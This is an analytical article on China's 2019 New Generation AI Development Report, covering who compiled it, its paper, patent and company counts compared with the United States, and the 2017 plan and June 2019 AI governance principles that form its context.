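# The China New Generation AI Development Report 2019

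## Who made the report, where it was released and how the press covered it

The China New Generation AI Development Report 2019 (中国新一代人工智能发展报告2019) is a survey of artificial intelligence in China by a research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology. It came out on 24 May 2019 at the annual Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. The compilers compared China with other countries, above all the United States, on research papers, patents, companies and funds. They also looked at other governments' AI strategies, cooperation between universities and business, and AI teaching in Chinese schools and universities. This outline of the contents is based on Xing's *Experts say more work needed on AI* (2019), a news story of fewer than 500 words in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, not on the report itself.

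Six days before the ministry's report came out, a different institute released a report with almost the same name at a congress in Tianjin. The two are easy to confuse, which can lead readers to think the ministry's report was released in Tianjin.

### The 2017 plan and the ministry's research centre

The words "new generation" in the title refer to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The council wanted Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020 (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2025 it wanted major breakthroughs in basic theory and some technologies at a world-leading level, and by 2030 it wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. It also set targets for the core AI industry to pass 150 billion yuan in 2020,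 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

The council also wrote that China already ranked second in the world in international papers and patented inventions. But it said the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top specialists than it needed.

Much of the work of carrying out the plan fell to the ministry. In a speech on 31 October 2019, summarised in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), vice-minister Li Meng listed what the ministry had done so far: a national research project on new-generation AI, 15 open innovation platforms that relied on leading companies, a governance committee with its own set of principles, and pilot zones in six cities. With so many programmes running and a first deadline in 2020, the ministry had an obvious use for regular measurements of the country's progress.

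That motive is an inference from the dates and targets, since Xing's story never mentions the 2017 plan. A report released at the same forum the next year gives the inference some support. Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020) described the later report as covering the "implementation plan" for new-generation AI, along with challenges and trends. The English is imprecise, but "implementation plan" most likely means progress in carrying out the 2017 plan.

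Xing writes that the Research Center for AI Development, which the ministry set up in 2018, compiled the report, and credits no other institution. Xinhua credited the 2020 report to researchers from more than ten "units" (the usual Chinese term for a workplace or public body), but named only one, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development. The 2019 report may also have had many contributors, but Xing's story isn't enough to confirm this.

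### Zhao Zhiyun's part in it

Zhao Zhiyun is the person most often associated with the centre. Wuhan University's *A Reflection on the Scientific and Technological Information Work* (2021), an account of a seminar that Zhao held there on 29 May 2021, describes Zhao as director of the ministry's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Research Center, which is almost certainly the body in Xing's story under a fuller name. It also lists Zhao as director and Party secretary of the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a state institute that gathers and analyses information on science and technology.

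Zhao held these posts in 2021, which doesn't prove that Zhao held them two years earlier. The tie to ISTIC goes back to at least 2019. *Bibliometric analysis on tendency and topics of artificial intelligence over last decade* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the institute, lists Zhao among its seven authors. Zhao may well have headed the ministry's AI research centre in May 2019 too, but this is unconfirmed, as is the idea that Zhao presented the report in Shanghai. Xing's story quotes the centre's deputy director, Li Xiuquan, and does not mention Zhao.

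Zhao's other work still gives a fair idea of what kind of institution ISTIC is. The Chinese term for its field, *qingbao*, can mean either "information" or "intelligence", and at Wuhan Zhao used it to mean advice to decision-makers. Zhao compared the job to serving as "ears and eyes" and as staff officers. For ministries and local governments, Zhao said, this meant intelligence on bottleneck technologies such as chips, and early warning of disruptive ones. Zhao said companies needed the service even more than government departments did.

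Much of this work is counting. Gao and colleagues tallied AI articles by year and by country, mapped which countries' researchers wrote papers together, and identified the best-known institutions. ISTIC and Peking University later produced a Global AI Innovation Index that scores 46 countries. The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows* covered an edition in which the United States scored 77.97 and China 58.01. According to Xing, the 2019 report ranked China against its rivals by papers and patents, which would be familiar work for people with this training. Neither Xing nor Wuhan University links ISTIC to the report, however, and it is unclear whether the institute supplied any of the data.

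### Shanghai, not Tianjin

The ministry had founded the Pujiang Innovation Forum in 2008 with the Shanghai government, Tongji University and others. According to Tongji University's *2019 Pujiang Innovation Forum Successfully Held in Shanghai* (2019), the grand opening took place on 25 May, a day after the report came out. There, the minister, Wang Zhigang, gave a keynote speech and joined Shanghai's mayor in launching a national pilot area for AI in the city. The university didn't name the report in its notice, but it wrote that participants would publish a series of think-tank studies during the forum, a description that fits the ministry's report.

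The Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies (CINGAI) wrote the other report and released it on 18 May 2019 at the third World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin government had founded CINGAI at the first congress in 2017. The Chinese titles of the two reports differ by four characters, 科技产业 ("science and technology industry").

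| | The 2019 report | The Tianjin report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese title | 中国新一代人工智能发展报告2019 | 中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告2019 |
| Author | The ministry's AI research centre | CINGAI |
| Release | 24 May 2019, Shanghai | 18 May 2019, Tianjin |
| Event | Pujiang Innovation Forum | World Intelligence Congress |
| Person quoted | Li Xiuquan, deputy director | Liu Gang, chief economist |
| Figures that give it away | About 74,000 Chinese AI papers, 2013 to 2018 | 745 Chinese AI companies; 19,374 papers in 2018 |

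The extra words in the Tianjin title describe its subject, an industry that CINGAI set out to map company by company. Liu (2019), in *我国人工智能经济将迎来黄金发展期* ("Our country's AI economy is about to enter a golden age"), summarised the results for Guangming Daily, a newspaper of the Communist Party. By the end of February 2019, CINGAI's researchers had found 745 AI companies in China, 21.67% of the 3,438 they counted worldwide. Only the United States had more, with 1,446. Beijing had 43.2% of the Chinese companies. Three quarters of the 745 applied AI in industries such as manufacturing, finance or retail, and few worked on the underlying technology. The researchers also traced ties of technology, investment and staff among the companies. Five large platform companies, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, accounted for 11.3% of all the ties.

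Two accounts of the same Tianjin report differ on what its count of research papers covers. Xinhua's *China's academic ecology fuels AI industry* (2019), an English story from the state news agency, reported that 94 Chinese universities published 19,374 AI papers in 2018 and that this "surpassed that of the United States". Liu gives the same number for the same universities but calls the papers 国内论文 (domestic papers), which presumably means papers in Chinese publications. For international work, Liu reports that a search of Scopus, a large international database of academic literature, found 45,913 AI papers by researchers at 141 Chinese universities and 12 other institutions.

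Liu was CINGAI's chief economist and was much closer to the data than Xinhua. If Liu's reading is right, Xinhua's comparison with the United States makes little sense. American researchers have no comparable separate domestic literature, so it is unclear which American total a count of Chinese domestic papers could have exceeded. Liu's article contains no such comparison, and Xinhua may have mistakenly applied a remark about another number to this one.

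Liu's two figures cannot be added together, because they cover different periods and the Scopus count includes more universities. The domestic count covers only 2018, while the Scopus count ends on 28 February 2019 and has no stated start date. Xinhua also seems to have made a smaller error. It wrote that 94 universities had set up AI schools or institutes, but in Liu's version 94 universities were active in AI and together created 40 such schools and institutes in 2018.

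The figure of roughly 74,000 papers that Xing reports from Shanghai covers six years and comes from a different team, so these numbers neither correct nor contradict it. Any source that attributes 19,374 or 745 to the 2019 report has confused the two publications.

Readers of the English-language press could easily have confused the two reports. China Daily's website carried Xinhua's story on 21 May and Xing's on 25 May. Both stories described a new Chinese report on AI and compared China's output of papers with America's, but neither gave the report's title. Only the names of the institutes and cities show that the stories are about different reports.

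### What the coverage chose to tell

Xing began by reporting that China published the most AI papers in the world, while American research remained the most influential. The headline, "Experts say more work needed on AI", emphasized China's weaknesses, as did most of the detail that followed. Xing reported that the United States was ahead in the scale of its companies and funds, that China was short of basic theoretical research, and that Chinese universities and businesses did not work together enough.

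The State Council had already made the complaint about basic theory in the 2017 plan, in much the same words, as a reason for putting effort into AI. When a state newspaper reported the gap from a ministry's own report, it was repeating part of the official argument for closing it. Xing's headline is therefore weak evidence of independent criticism by the newspaper or the centre.

The "experts" in the headline were Li Xiuquan and Wang Yingchun, director of the Shanghai Science and Technology Development Research Center. Li said that China and the United States were the two main pillars of the world's AI research network and cooperated with each other more than any other pair of countries. Li also made the sharpest criticism in the story, that Chinese AI research was "largely limited within universities" and that little of it reached the market. Wang, by contrast, said that teams from Shanghai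 universities often start businesses in neighbouring provinces. (Xing's text puts Suzhou in Zhejiang province, but it is in Jiangsu, as the story's photo caption says.) Xing did not quote any companies, foreign researchers or people outside research policy.

A week before Li's criticism, Xinhua had built its whole story from Tianjin on the opposite claim, that academic research was driving the AI industry. It quoted Liu Gang as saying that application-oriented research had given companies a big technical boost. Both claims can be true because the two institutes used different methods. CINGAI started from existing companies and asked where their technology and people came from, which finds successful transfers but misses research that never left the laboratory. The ministry's AI research centre compared countries, and Xing reports that Israel and the United States did better by that standard.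 The institutes also had different things to promote. CINGAI, with the Tianjin government among its founders, was presenting an industry's rise at that city's own congress, and Liu's article for Guangming Daily has a "golden age" in its title. Huanqiu, the state-run Chinese-language website of the Global Times, republished the article in June.

Xing's story does not name the database behind the paper counts or explain how the centre decided what counts as an AI paper, and readers would need both to judge the findings. It also does not mention ethics or safety. This is weak evidence about the report itself, because a short news story has room for only a few findings and other press accounts of such surveys omit the same topics. Xinhua's stories on the Tianjin report and the 2020 report, like Liu's much longer article, cover only companies, papers, patents and universities. Vice-minister Li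 Meng, speaking in Beijing that October, did include the governance committee and its principles among the ministry's achievements.

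## How the report measured China's progress in AI

The ministry's AI research centre measured progress mostly by counting papers, patents, companies, money raised and university courses. Xing's story gives some of the totals, and Zhu's article on the Shanghai news site Shine, *China has AI pluses and minuses*, gives more detailed figures for several of them. Zhu also names a second issuing body, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, which Xinhua also credited with the 2020 report. Neither Xing nor Zhu explains how the centre counted papers, so the counts can't be rerun. However, other teams were counting AI papers at about the same time, and their results offer a check.

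### Papers

Xing reports that more than 300,000 AI papers were published worldwide from 2013 to 2018, including about 74,000 by Chinese researchers and 52,000 by Americans. Zhu gives the two national figures as 74,400 and 51,800. Because the worldwide total exceeds 300,000, China's share was at most about 25% and the American share at most about 17%. Chinese researchers published about 1.4 times as many papers as Americans.

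A study by the scientific publisher Elsevier, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other partners, found almost the same shares. According to Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’*, China produced 24% of the world's AI papers from 2013 to 2017 and the United States produced 17%. The match is reassuring, but Elsevier owns the Scopus database, and if the ministry's centre also used Scopus, the two counts are not fully independent.

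The totals are much less reliable than the shares. Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 study from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States, counted over 143,000 AI papers in 2018 alone, nearly half of the ministry's total for six years. China Daily (2025) reported that a later white paper by Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science gives a figure of 308,900 AI journal papers for 2015 alone. There is no agreed definition of the field, so a paper about reading X-rays with a neural network might count as AI, medicine or both. A team that uses a broad definition will find several times as many papers as one that uses a narrow definition.

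The date of China's lead also depends on such choices. Cady and Etzioni found that China passed the United States in 2006. According to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), the white paper puts China in the lead worldwide only since 2018. The dates may differ partly because the sources compare China with different rivals. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, treats the European Union as a single bloc and shows China overtaking it in 2017.

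Another hidden choice is whether a paper with one author in Beijing and one in Boston counts fully for both countries or half for each. This probably makes little difference to the Chinese and American totals. Cady and Etzioni gave both countries full credit, and only 5.6% of their Chinese papers also counted as American.

### Why more papers did not mean more influence

Xing writes that the United States led in citation impact but gives no figure. Elsevier's analysts measured it by dividing the citations a paper received by the number expected for a paper of the same type, year and subject, so a score of 1 is roughly the world average. The score for Chinese AI papers rose from 0.72 in 2013 to 0.96 in 2017. The score for American papers peaked at 1.96 in 2014 and was 1.49 in 2017.

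Multiplying each country's share of papers by its citation impact gives a rough idea of its share of all citations:

- China: 24% × 0.96 ≈ 23%
- United States: 17% × 1.49 ≈ 25%

So China could publish 40% more papers than the United States and still have slightly less influence in total. The estimate slightly overstates China's influence because it applies the 2017 impact figures to all five years, and the gap was wider at the start of the period. Stanford's index for 2019 also put American citation impact about 50% above China's, according to ICT.Moscow's *AI Index 2019*, but it used the same kind of measure and may have drawn on the same data.

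Papers can have low citation impact because few foreign researchers come across them, not only because the research is poor. Maria de Kleijn, a senior vice president at Elsevier, told Caixin Global that the language barrier was one reason for the "relative isolation" of Chinese researchers, who also moved abroad less and participated less in international projects. Sun Zhenan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that Europe and the United States dominated the field's leading conferences, but also saw "obvious shortcomings" in Chinese academic innovation.

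Simple citation averages also depend on the age of the papers. *China's SCI-indexed publications* (2020) quotes ISTIC's figures for all the sciences. Chinese papers from 2009 to 2019 averaged 10.92 citations each, against a world average of 12.68, which placed China 16th among 22 large producers. Over roughly the same years, China's share of the world's papers more than doubled, so an unusually large part of its output was recent and had had little time to collect citations. Elsevier removed this effect by comparing papers only with others from the same year, so the age of China's papers can't explain the 0.96.

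Li Xiuquan's remark that China and the United States had the strongest research link in the world probably doesn't contradict the talk of isolation. Two countries that publish this much can have more joint papers than any other pair even if most of their researchers never work with the other side. The 5.6% overlap in the Allen Institute's data is consistent with this. The link has lasted. In data up to 2024, researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all had China as their strongest collaborator in AI, according to Ellis (2025), *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, a press release from the research data company Digital Science.

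### Patents, companies and funds

The coverage gives only the ranking for patents, with the United States ahead. Xing doesn't say whether the centre counted applications or granted patents. The difference matters because an application shows only that somebody asked for protection. Neither count separates fundamental inventions from trivial ones.

Zhu reports that there were 15,916 AI companies in the world in 2018, of which 4,567 were American and 3,341 Chinese, and that 13,331 companies had raised more than $78.5 billion. Zhu credits the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, for the funding figures and apparently for the company counts too. The $78.5 billion probably covers several years, because it would be remarkable for 84% of all AI companies to raise money in a single year.

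The Tianjin report counted only 745 Chinese companies and 3,438 worldwide. China's share is almost the same in both counts, at 21% and 22%, but the American share is 29% in the larger count and 42% in the smaller one. The United States therefore leads in both, but by very different margins. A company count also gives a start-up with five employees the same weight as Baidu.

Zhu reports that Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta had 83% of China's AI companies and 95% of the funding. The national figures therefore mostly reflect these three regions.

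### Basic theory and the route out of the university

According to Xing, the centre concluded that China lacked basic theoretical research and that its universities and companies worked together too little. Xing offers no measurement for the first complaint, but others shared it. Zhang and Wang (2019), two researchers at the State Council's think tank, wrote in July that China invested too little in basic AI research compared with the United States. They also criticised its industrial base, its training of specialists and the poor connections between government data systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated China's 2018 public spending on AI research and found that it probably leaned towards applied work and experimental development. CSET's estimate is more useful support because it comes from budget data and from outside the Chinese government, whose bodies could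 have been repeating each other.

There are better figures for the second complaint. According to Caixin Global's report on Elsevier's study, papers written jointly by academics and companies made up 2.3% of Chinese AI output between 1998 and 2017, compared with nearly 9% in the United States and 3% worldwide. China was therefore a little below the world average, while the United States was far above it. The centre chose a demanding standard by comparing China with the United States and Israel, the two leaders in this kind of collaboration.

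Li Xiuquan blamed the isolation of university research for how rarely it led to commercial products. This explanation is plausible. According to de Kleijn, people moved between universities and companies eight times as often in the United States as in China, which let American companies apply new results quickly. Researchers who change jobs take along know-how that never gets into a paper. A company that helps with a study learns the results early and can steer the work towards its own problems.

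Besides joint papers and job changes, universities can also transfer technology by licensing patents or founding companies. Xing reports no figure for technology transfer itself, so Li's "low rate" is hard to judge. Some later evidence counts against a very pessimistic view. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford summary of a 2026 working paper by Hanming Fang and colleagues, reports that the stock market values AI patents above other patents in both countries, including those that Chinese universities and state-owned companies hold.

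### Education and foreign strategies

Xing writes that more than 30 Chinese universities had opened schools of AI by the time of the 2019 report, and that 75 had set up majors in AI or in AI combined with another subject. Zhu counts 85 programmes at the 75 universities. East China Normal University had published the country's first high-school textbook on AI in 2018, and 40 high schools were trying out AI lessons. These measures cover what institutions offered, but not how many students enrolled, who taught them or what they learned. A four-year degree that began in 2019 would produce no graduates until 2023.

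Xinhua reported from the 2020 edition that 180 universities received approval for undergraduate AI programmes in 2019, many more than the year before. It also reported that 11 universities had set up AI colleges or research institutes. The earlier figure was more than 30, so the 11 presumably includes only new ones or a narrower category.

The centre also counted other governments' national AI strategies, without weighting them by budget. Twelve countries announced strategies in 2018, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and another 11 were preparing theirs. Li took this as a sign that more countries had understood AI's importance.

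### The Allen Institute's forecast

Cady and Etzioni took the AI papers in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue of research, and ranked each year's papers by estimated citations. They then calculated each country's share of the top 50%, 10% and 1%. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would overtake the United States in the top 50% in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

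The method had some weaknesses. The researchers treated any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, which misclassified companies such as Alibaba, though fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had a .com affiliation. The linear forecast was riskier, because it projected six years ahead from only five years of growth. The data came from February 2019, when papers from 2018 had had little time to attract citations.

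The forecast for the top 10% came true by 2022 at the latest. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* tracks almost the same measure in OpenAlex, another research catalogue, and finds that China has overtaken the United States. The series ends in 2022 to give each paper three years to collect citations.

The outcome is less clear for the most-cited papers. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States fell from 64 to 46 over the same period but was still ahead, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*. The forecast covered a much larger group, since 1% of the Allen Institute's papers for 2018 would be about 1,430. ISTIC's researchers also found in July 2026 that China had fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences than the United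 States, 刘 (2026) reported in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* ("Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 released"). Neither comparison is a direct test of the 1% forecast, but both suggest that it was a little early.

### From the 2020 edition to the 2026 index

Xinhua reported that the 2020 edition put China's AI papers for 2019 at 28,700, up 12.4% from 2018. That implies about 25,500 papers in 2018, a third of the 74,400 that Zhu gives for the six years to 2018. The two editions are consistent only if output had grown very fast, from an average of under 10,000 papers a year between 2013 and 2017, or if the compilers had changed their method. Fast growth is believable, since China published 3.5 times as many peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019 as in 2014, according to Stanford's 2021 index.

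China also received more than 30,000 AI patent applications in 2019, up 52.4%. Chinese researchers had written 21 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of the previous five years, which put the country second. The three leading regions again had exactly 83% of the companies, so the compilers may have reused the old figure.

ISTIC and Peking University's Global AI Innovation Index is a separate series from the 2019 report, but Li Xiuquan, who commented on its 2026 edition as head of an ISTIC research centre, is almost certainly the same person who spoke for the ministry's centre in 2019. The index uses 41 indicators in five groups: basic support, resources and environment, research, industry, and international cooperation. For 2025, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, which put China about 20 points ahead of the third country. The American lead shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96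 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. If it kept shrinking by two points a year, China would draw level around 2034, four years after the State Council's 2030 target for making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation. 刘 doesn't give the weights of the indicators, and different weights could produce a different gap.

Much of what ISTIC now measures is missing from the coverage of the 2019 report. The index includes data centres, computing power, influential machine-learning models and open-source activity. ISTIC's researchers also compared the prices of models and found that leading Chinese ones cost about a quarter of the American price per token (a small unit of text that a model processes). They put China's share of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 at 88.7%. They tracked people as well as degree programmes. In the 2025 edition, China for the first time had more authors with papers at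 top conferences than the United States, with over 3,000 in five years, according to 郜 (2025).

The ranking has changed on only some of the older measures. The recent figures in the first three rows below come from China Services Info, and those in the last row come from The Next Web (2026).

| Measure | The 2019 report, according to the press | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | China at most 25%, US at most 17% (2013–2018) | China 17.8%, US 7.6% (2024) |
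| Citations | US ahead in citation impact | China 20.6% of all citations, US 12.6% (2024) |
| Patents | US ahead | China 74.2% of patents granted, US 12.1% (2024) |
| Funds | US ahead | US $285.9 billion in private investment, China $12.4 billion (2025) |

The two figures for China's share of papers come from different counts, so the share has not necessarily fallen. The Fudan white paper puts it at 29% for the same year, 2024. China now publishes more than twice as many AI papers as the United States, which is a more informative comparison than the two shares.

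China has overtaken the United States in total citations mainly by publishing more papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.16 for China and 1.66 for the United States, so the average American paper still attracts over 40% more citations than the average Chinese paper, close to its advantage in 2017.

Similarly, China now has a very large lead in patents granted, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. SCCEI reports that Chinese inventors cite American frontier research far more than Americans cite Chinese work.

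The two countries' best models are closer in performance than any of these counts would suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of language models. The United States still produced more notable models in 2025, 59 to China's 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

China remains furthest behind in funding. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, and ISTIC's researchers found that the gap in venture capital had widened. The private investment figures may leave out some Chinese state money, but CSET estimated that government-backed venture funds put at most billions of dollars a year into companies' AI work, which would make little difference to a gap of more than $270 billion.

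## What the report said about governance, ethics and responsible AI

It is unclear whether the 2019 report discussed governance, ethics, law or safety. The full text, a table of contents and a detailed Chinese summary do not appear to be online, and the press stories about the report don't mention these subjects. The best available guides are the 2017 plan, which the compilers' ministry had to carry out, and the principles that a committee of the same ministry published 24 days after the report. Their wording appears below only as context and is not taken from the 2019 report.

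### What the 2017 plan asked for

The State Council gave its goals for law and ethics the same deadlines as its goals for industry. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, they come to this:

| By | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" |
| 2025 | First AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
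| 2030 | More comprehensive laws and regulations, and a system of ethical norms and policies |

These goals are much vaguer than the industrial ones. The council set a target in yuan for the AI industry at each deadline, but no measure of progress in ethics. A survey that mostly counted papers, patents and companies would have had little to count here, which may be one reason the press reported nothing on the subject.

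The council wanted research into who bears civil and criminal liability when AI causes harm, and a system for tracing responsibility. It wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots to come early, because these products were already close to wide use. It also wanted a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and plans for emergencies.

In a separate passage on security, the council asked for an early-warning system, tests and certificates for AI products, and studies of how AI affects national security and state secrets. Regulators would hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the products. The council wanted tougher discipline for companies that abused data, violated privacy or acted unethically. It set jobs as the near-term focus and social ethics as the long-term one.

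The council also listed security among the benefits of AI. It wanted to use video analysis and biometric identification for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. It wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which would help keep society stable. Many foreign readers would consider this a risk of AI.

### The eight principles of June 2019

The ministry created its governance committee, in Chinese 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), early that year. Liu Yang (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, dates this to February, but its chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). New America lists seven members: four university scholars including Xue, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company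 Megvii. The list may be missing a name, because the bookseller Donner says Gao Qiqi, who is on it, is one of eight members.

No source links Zhao or the ministry's AI research centre to the drafting. The centre's staff could well have known about it, because the minister, Wang Zhigang, said in May that the committee was working on principles. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) reports rounds of consultation and suggestions from the public. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting.

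The committee published its principles on 17 June 2019 and addressed them to all parties involved in developing AI. Some are aimed at a narrower group:

1. Harmony and friendliness. Everyone who develops AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, respect human rights, safeguard the security of society and prevent misuse.
2. Fairness and justice. People who collect data, design algorithms and build or apply products should remove bias and discrimination at each of these stages. An English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences adds "as much as possible", which New America's translation does not have.
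3. Inclusion and sharing. This is mostly a task for governments and large companies: greener industry, smaller gaps between regions, AI education, help for disadvantaged groups to adapt, and no monopolies over data or platforms.
4. Respect for privacy. Anyone who handles personal information should keep within set limits when collecting, storing, processing and using it. People should be able to withdraw their consent. The committee opposed theft, tampering, leaks and other illegal collection or use.
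5. Safety and controllability. Developers should keep making systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that others can gradually come to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Systems should also withstand interference.
6. Shared responsibility. Developers, users and others involved should obey the law and ethical standards and discipline themselves. There should be a mechanism for deciding who answers for what, and people should learn of possible risks.
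7. Open collaboration. Governments, companies, universities, international bodies and the public should work together towards an international framework, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices".
8. Agile governance. Regulators should respect the way AI develops, find and resolve risks promptly, and apply the principles throughout a product's life. They should also keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI.

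The committee set no deadlines or penalties and named no regulator to enforce any of this. Even so, the document could meet the State Council's 2020 goal, which was only to have initial norms in some areas. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already released its own AI principles on 28 May, four days after the ministry's report, and an industry alliance had released a draft self-discipline pledge on 31 May.

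### "Responsible AI" and the two senses of anquan

The phrase "responsible AI" appears only in the subtitle of the principles, and the committee never defined it. Judging from the eight points, it means AI that people develop and use in line with the listed duties. The responsibility lies with developers, users and institutions, not with the machine. Huanqiu reported that vice-minister Li Meng used the phrase just as loosely in October 2019, saying the principles showed China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI.

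The State Council had already used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2017. "Safe" translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety from accidents and security against attack or threat. New America's translators often wrote "safe/secure" to keep both senses. But where the committee asked for the capacity to assess and manage *anquan*, they wrote "AI security", while the version on the academy's website has "AI safety". Readers of the two English versions could form quite different ideas of what the committee was worried about.

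The word *anquan* can have an even broader meaning. In August 2019, an AI conference in Shanghai issued legal guidelines on AI *anquan*, which CSET translated as "AI security". The guidelines cover software bugs, hackers, biased algorithms and structural unemployment.

"Reliable" means that a system works as people expect. "Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) could mean controllable by the person operating a machine, the company that made it, or the state. In Chinese technology policy, it can also mean free from dependence on foreign suppliers, as in the title of a journal's 2021 collection on the "safe and independently controllable" development of AI, which included a paper on AI ethics by Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen. Principle 5 lists the word among technical properties, so there it more likely refers to control by operators and regulators.

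### A driverless taxi as an example

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist because its software mistook the bicycle for a reflection, the failure is one of safety and reliability, whereas if a hacker disabled the brakes, it is one of security. The committee covered both in a single sentence of principle 5, where it asked for robust systems that withstand interference.

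The ban on bias applies if the software recognises adults better than children, and the privacy principle applies if the taxi company sells recordings of its passengers. A log of what the sensors detected would make the taxi traceable and help a court work out what went wrong.

But the committee didn't decide whether the manufacturer, the taxi company or the passenger should pay the cyclist. It only asked for a mechanism to divide responsibility. It also didn't specify whether the taxi must be as safe as an average human driver or, say, ten times safer. The principles offer little to taxi drivers who lose their jobs beyond general help for disadvantaged groups, although the State Council had named employment as the first thing to watch.

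Legal harms are the hardest case. If the police use the taxi's cameras to follow someone, and Chinese law allows it, the committee's words against illegal collection don't clearly apply. The privacy principle doesn't exempt the state, but it adds no restrictions on the state beyond existing law.

The two senses of *anquan* can also conflict. A remote switch that lets traffic police stop every taxi at once makes the fleet more controllable and probably safer in an emergency, but it also gives hackers a single target.

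### Did governance serve development or limit it?

One reading of these documents is that governance was meant to help AI grow. People are more willing to buy, approve and ride in driverless taxis if they trust them, and a few bad accidents could set the industry back for years. Neither document states this argument, but much of the wording fits it. The State Council wanted laws and ethical norms that "promote the development of AI", and put them in the same chapter as tax breaks and training. It wanted safety rules for self-driving cars "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". The committee also began with the aim of promoting AI's healthy development.

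The council and the committee also seem to have meant to set real limits. The council wanted discipline for abuses, and the committee wanted boundaries on personal data and a ban on malicious uses. A company that took these demands seriously would have to give up some profitable products. But the limits concern how people build and use AI, not how capable it may become. The committee didn't name any kind of system that nobody should build or any test result that should stop a project.

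The texts alone better support the view that governance served development. Whether the limits had any effect depended on what officials did next, and contemporaries already warned against judging China by its documents. Lucero (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, wrote that plans "do not always reflect reality". MERICS, a German research institute on China, titled its study of Chinese AI ethics *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.

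Some binding rules followed. By July 2026, according to Xinhua, China had brought AI into its cybersecurity law and issued special rules for generative AI and for deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes. It also started a pilot of ethics reviews in regions with national AI pilot zones. Discussing the pilot in an interview excerpted by China Daily (2026), the mathematician Zeng Tieyong said the main purpose of ethics governance was to set clear boundaries for the industry. That is closer to a real limit than anything in the 2019 principles, though it is one expert's description and not the text of a rule.

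### Losing control of advanced AI

Neither document describes an AI system that escapes human control in its main passages on ethics and safety. The State Council came closest when it called for international study of problems such as "robot alienation". It didn't explain the phrase, but the Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), is also the term for Marx's idea that what people make can gain power over them, so the council may have meant robots that turn against their makers.

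In its last sentence, the committee called for research and foresight on the potential risks of more advanced AI, but didn't say what those risks were. It wanted AI always to develop in a direction that benefits humankind (人类 in the Chinese original, although New America's translation has "society").

Officials at the time thought the danger was remote. Li Meng said in the October speech that "strong AI", meaning AI with general human-level abilities, was still rather distant. Li warned people not to underrate AI by assuming it would never advance, or to "deify" it by expecting strong AI soon, which led to fear. A month later, the former diplomat Fu Ying told a forum in Beijing that everyone knew superintelligence was still far away, but that AI already outperformed humans at a fast-growing range of specific tasks.

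Zhao's own view is unknown. No later speech or article by Zhao on AI governance has been found, though one may well exist. In later years the ministry still mainly emphasized growth in public. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister, told a forum in March 2024 that the government had always treated integrating AI with the economy as an important goal, according to the China Development Research Foundation.

### How the language had changed by 2026

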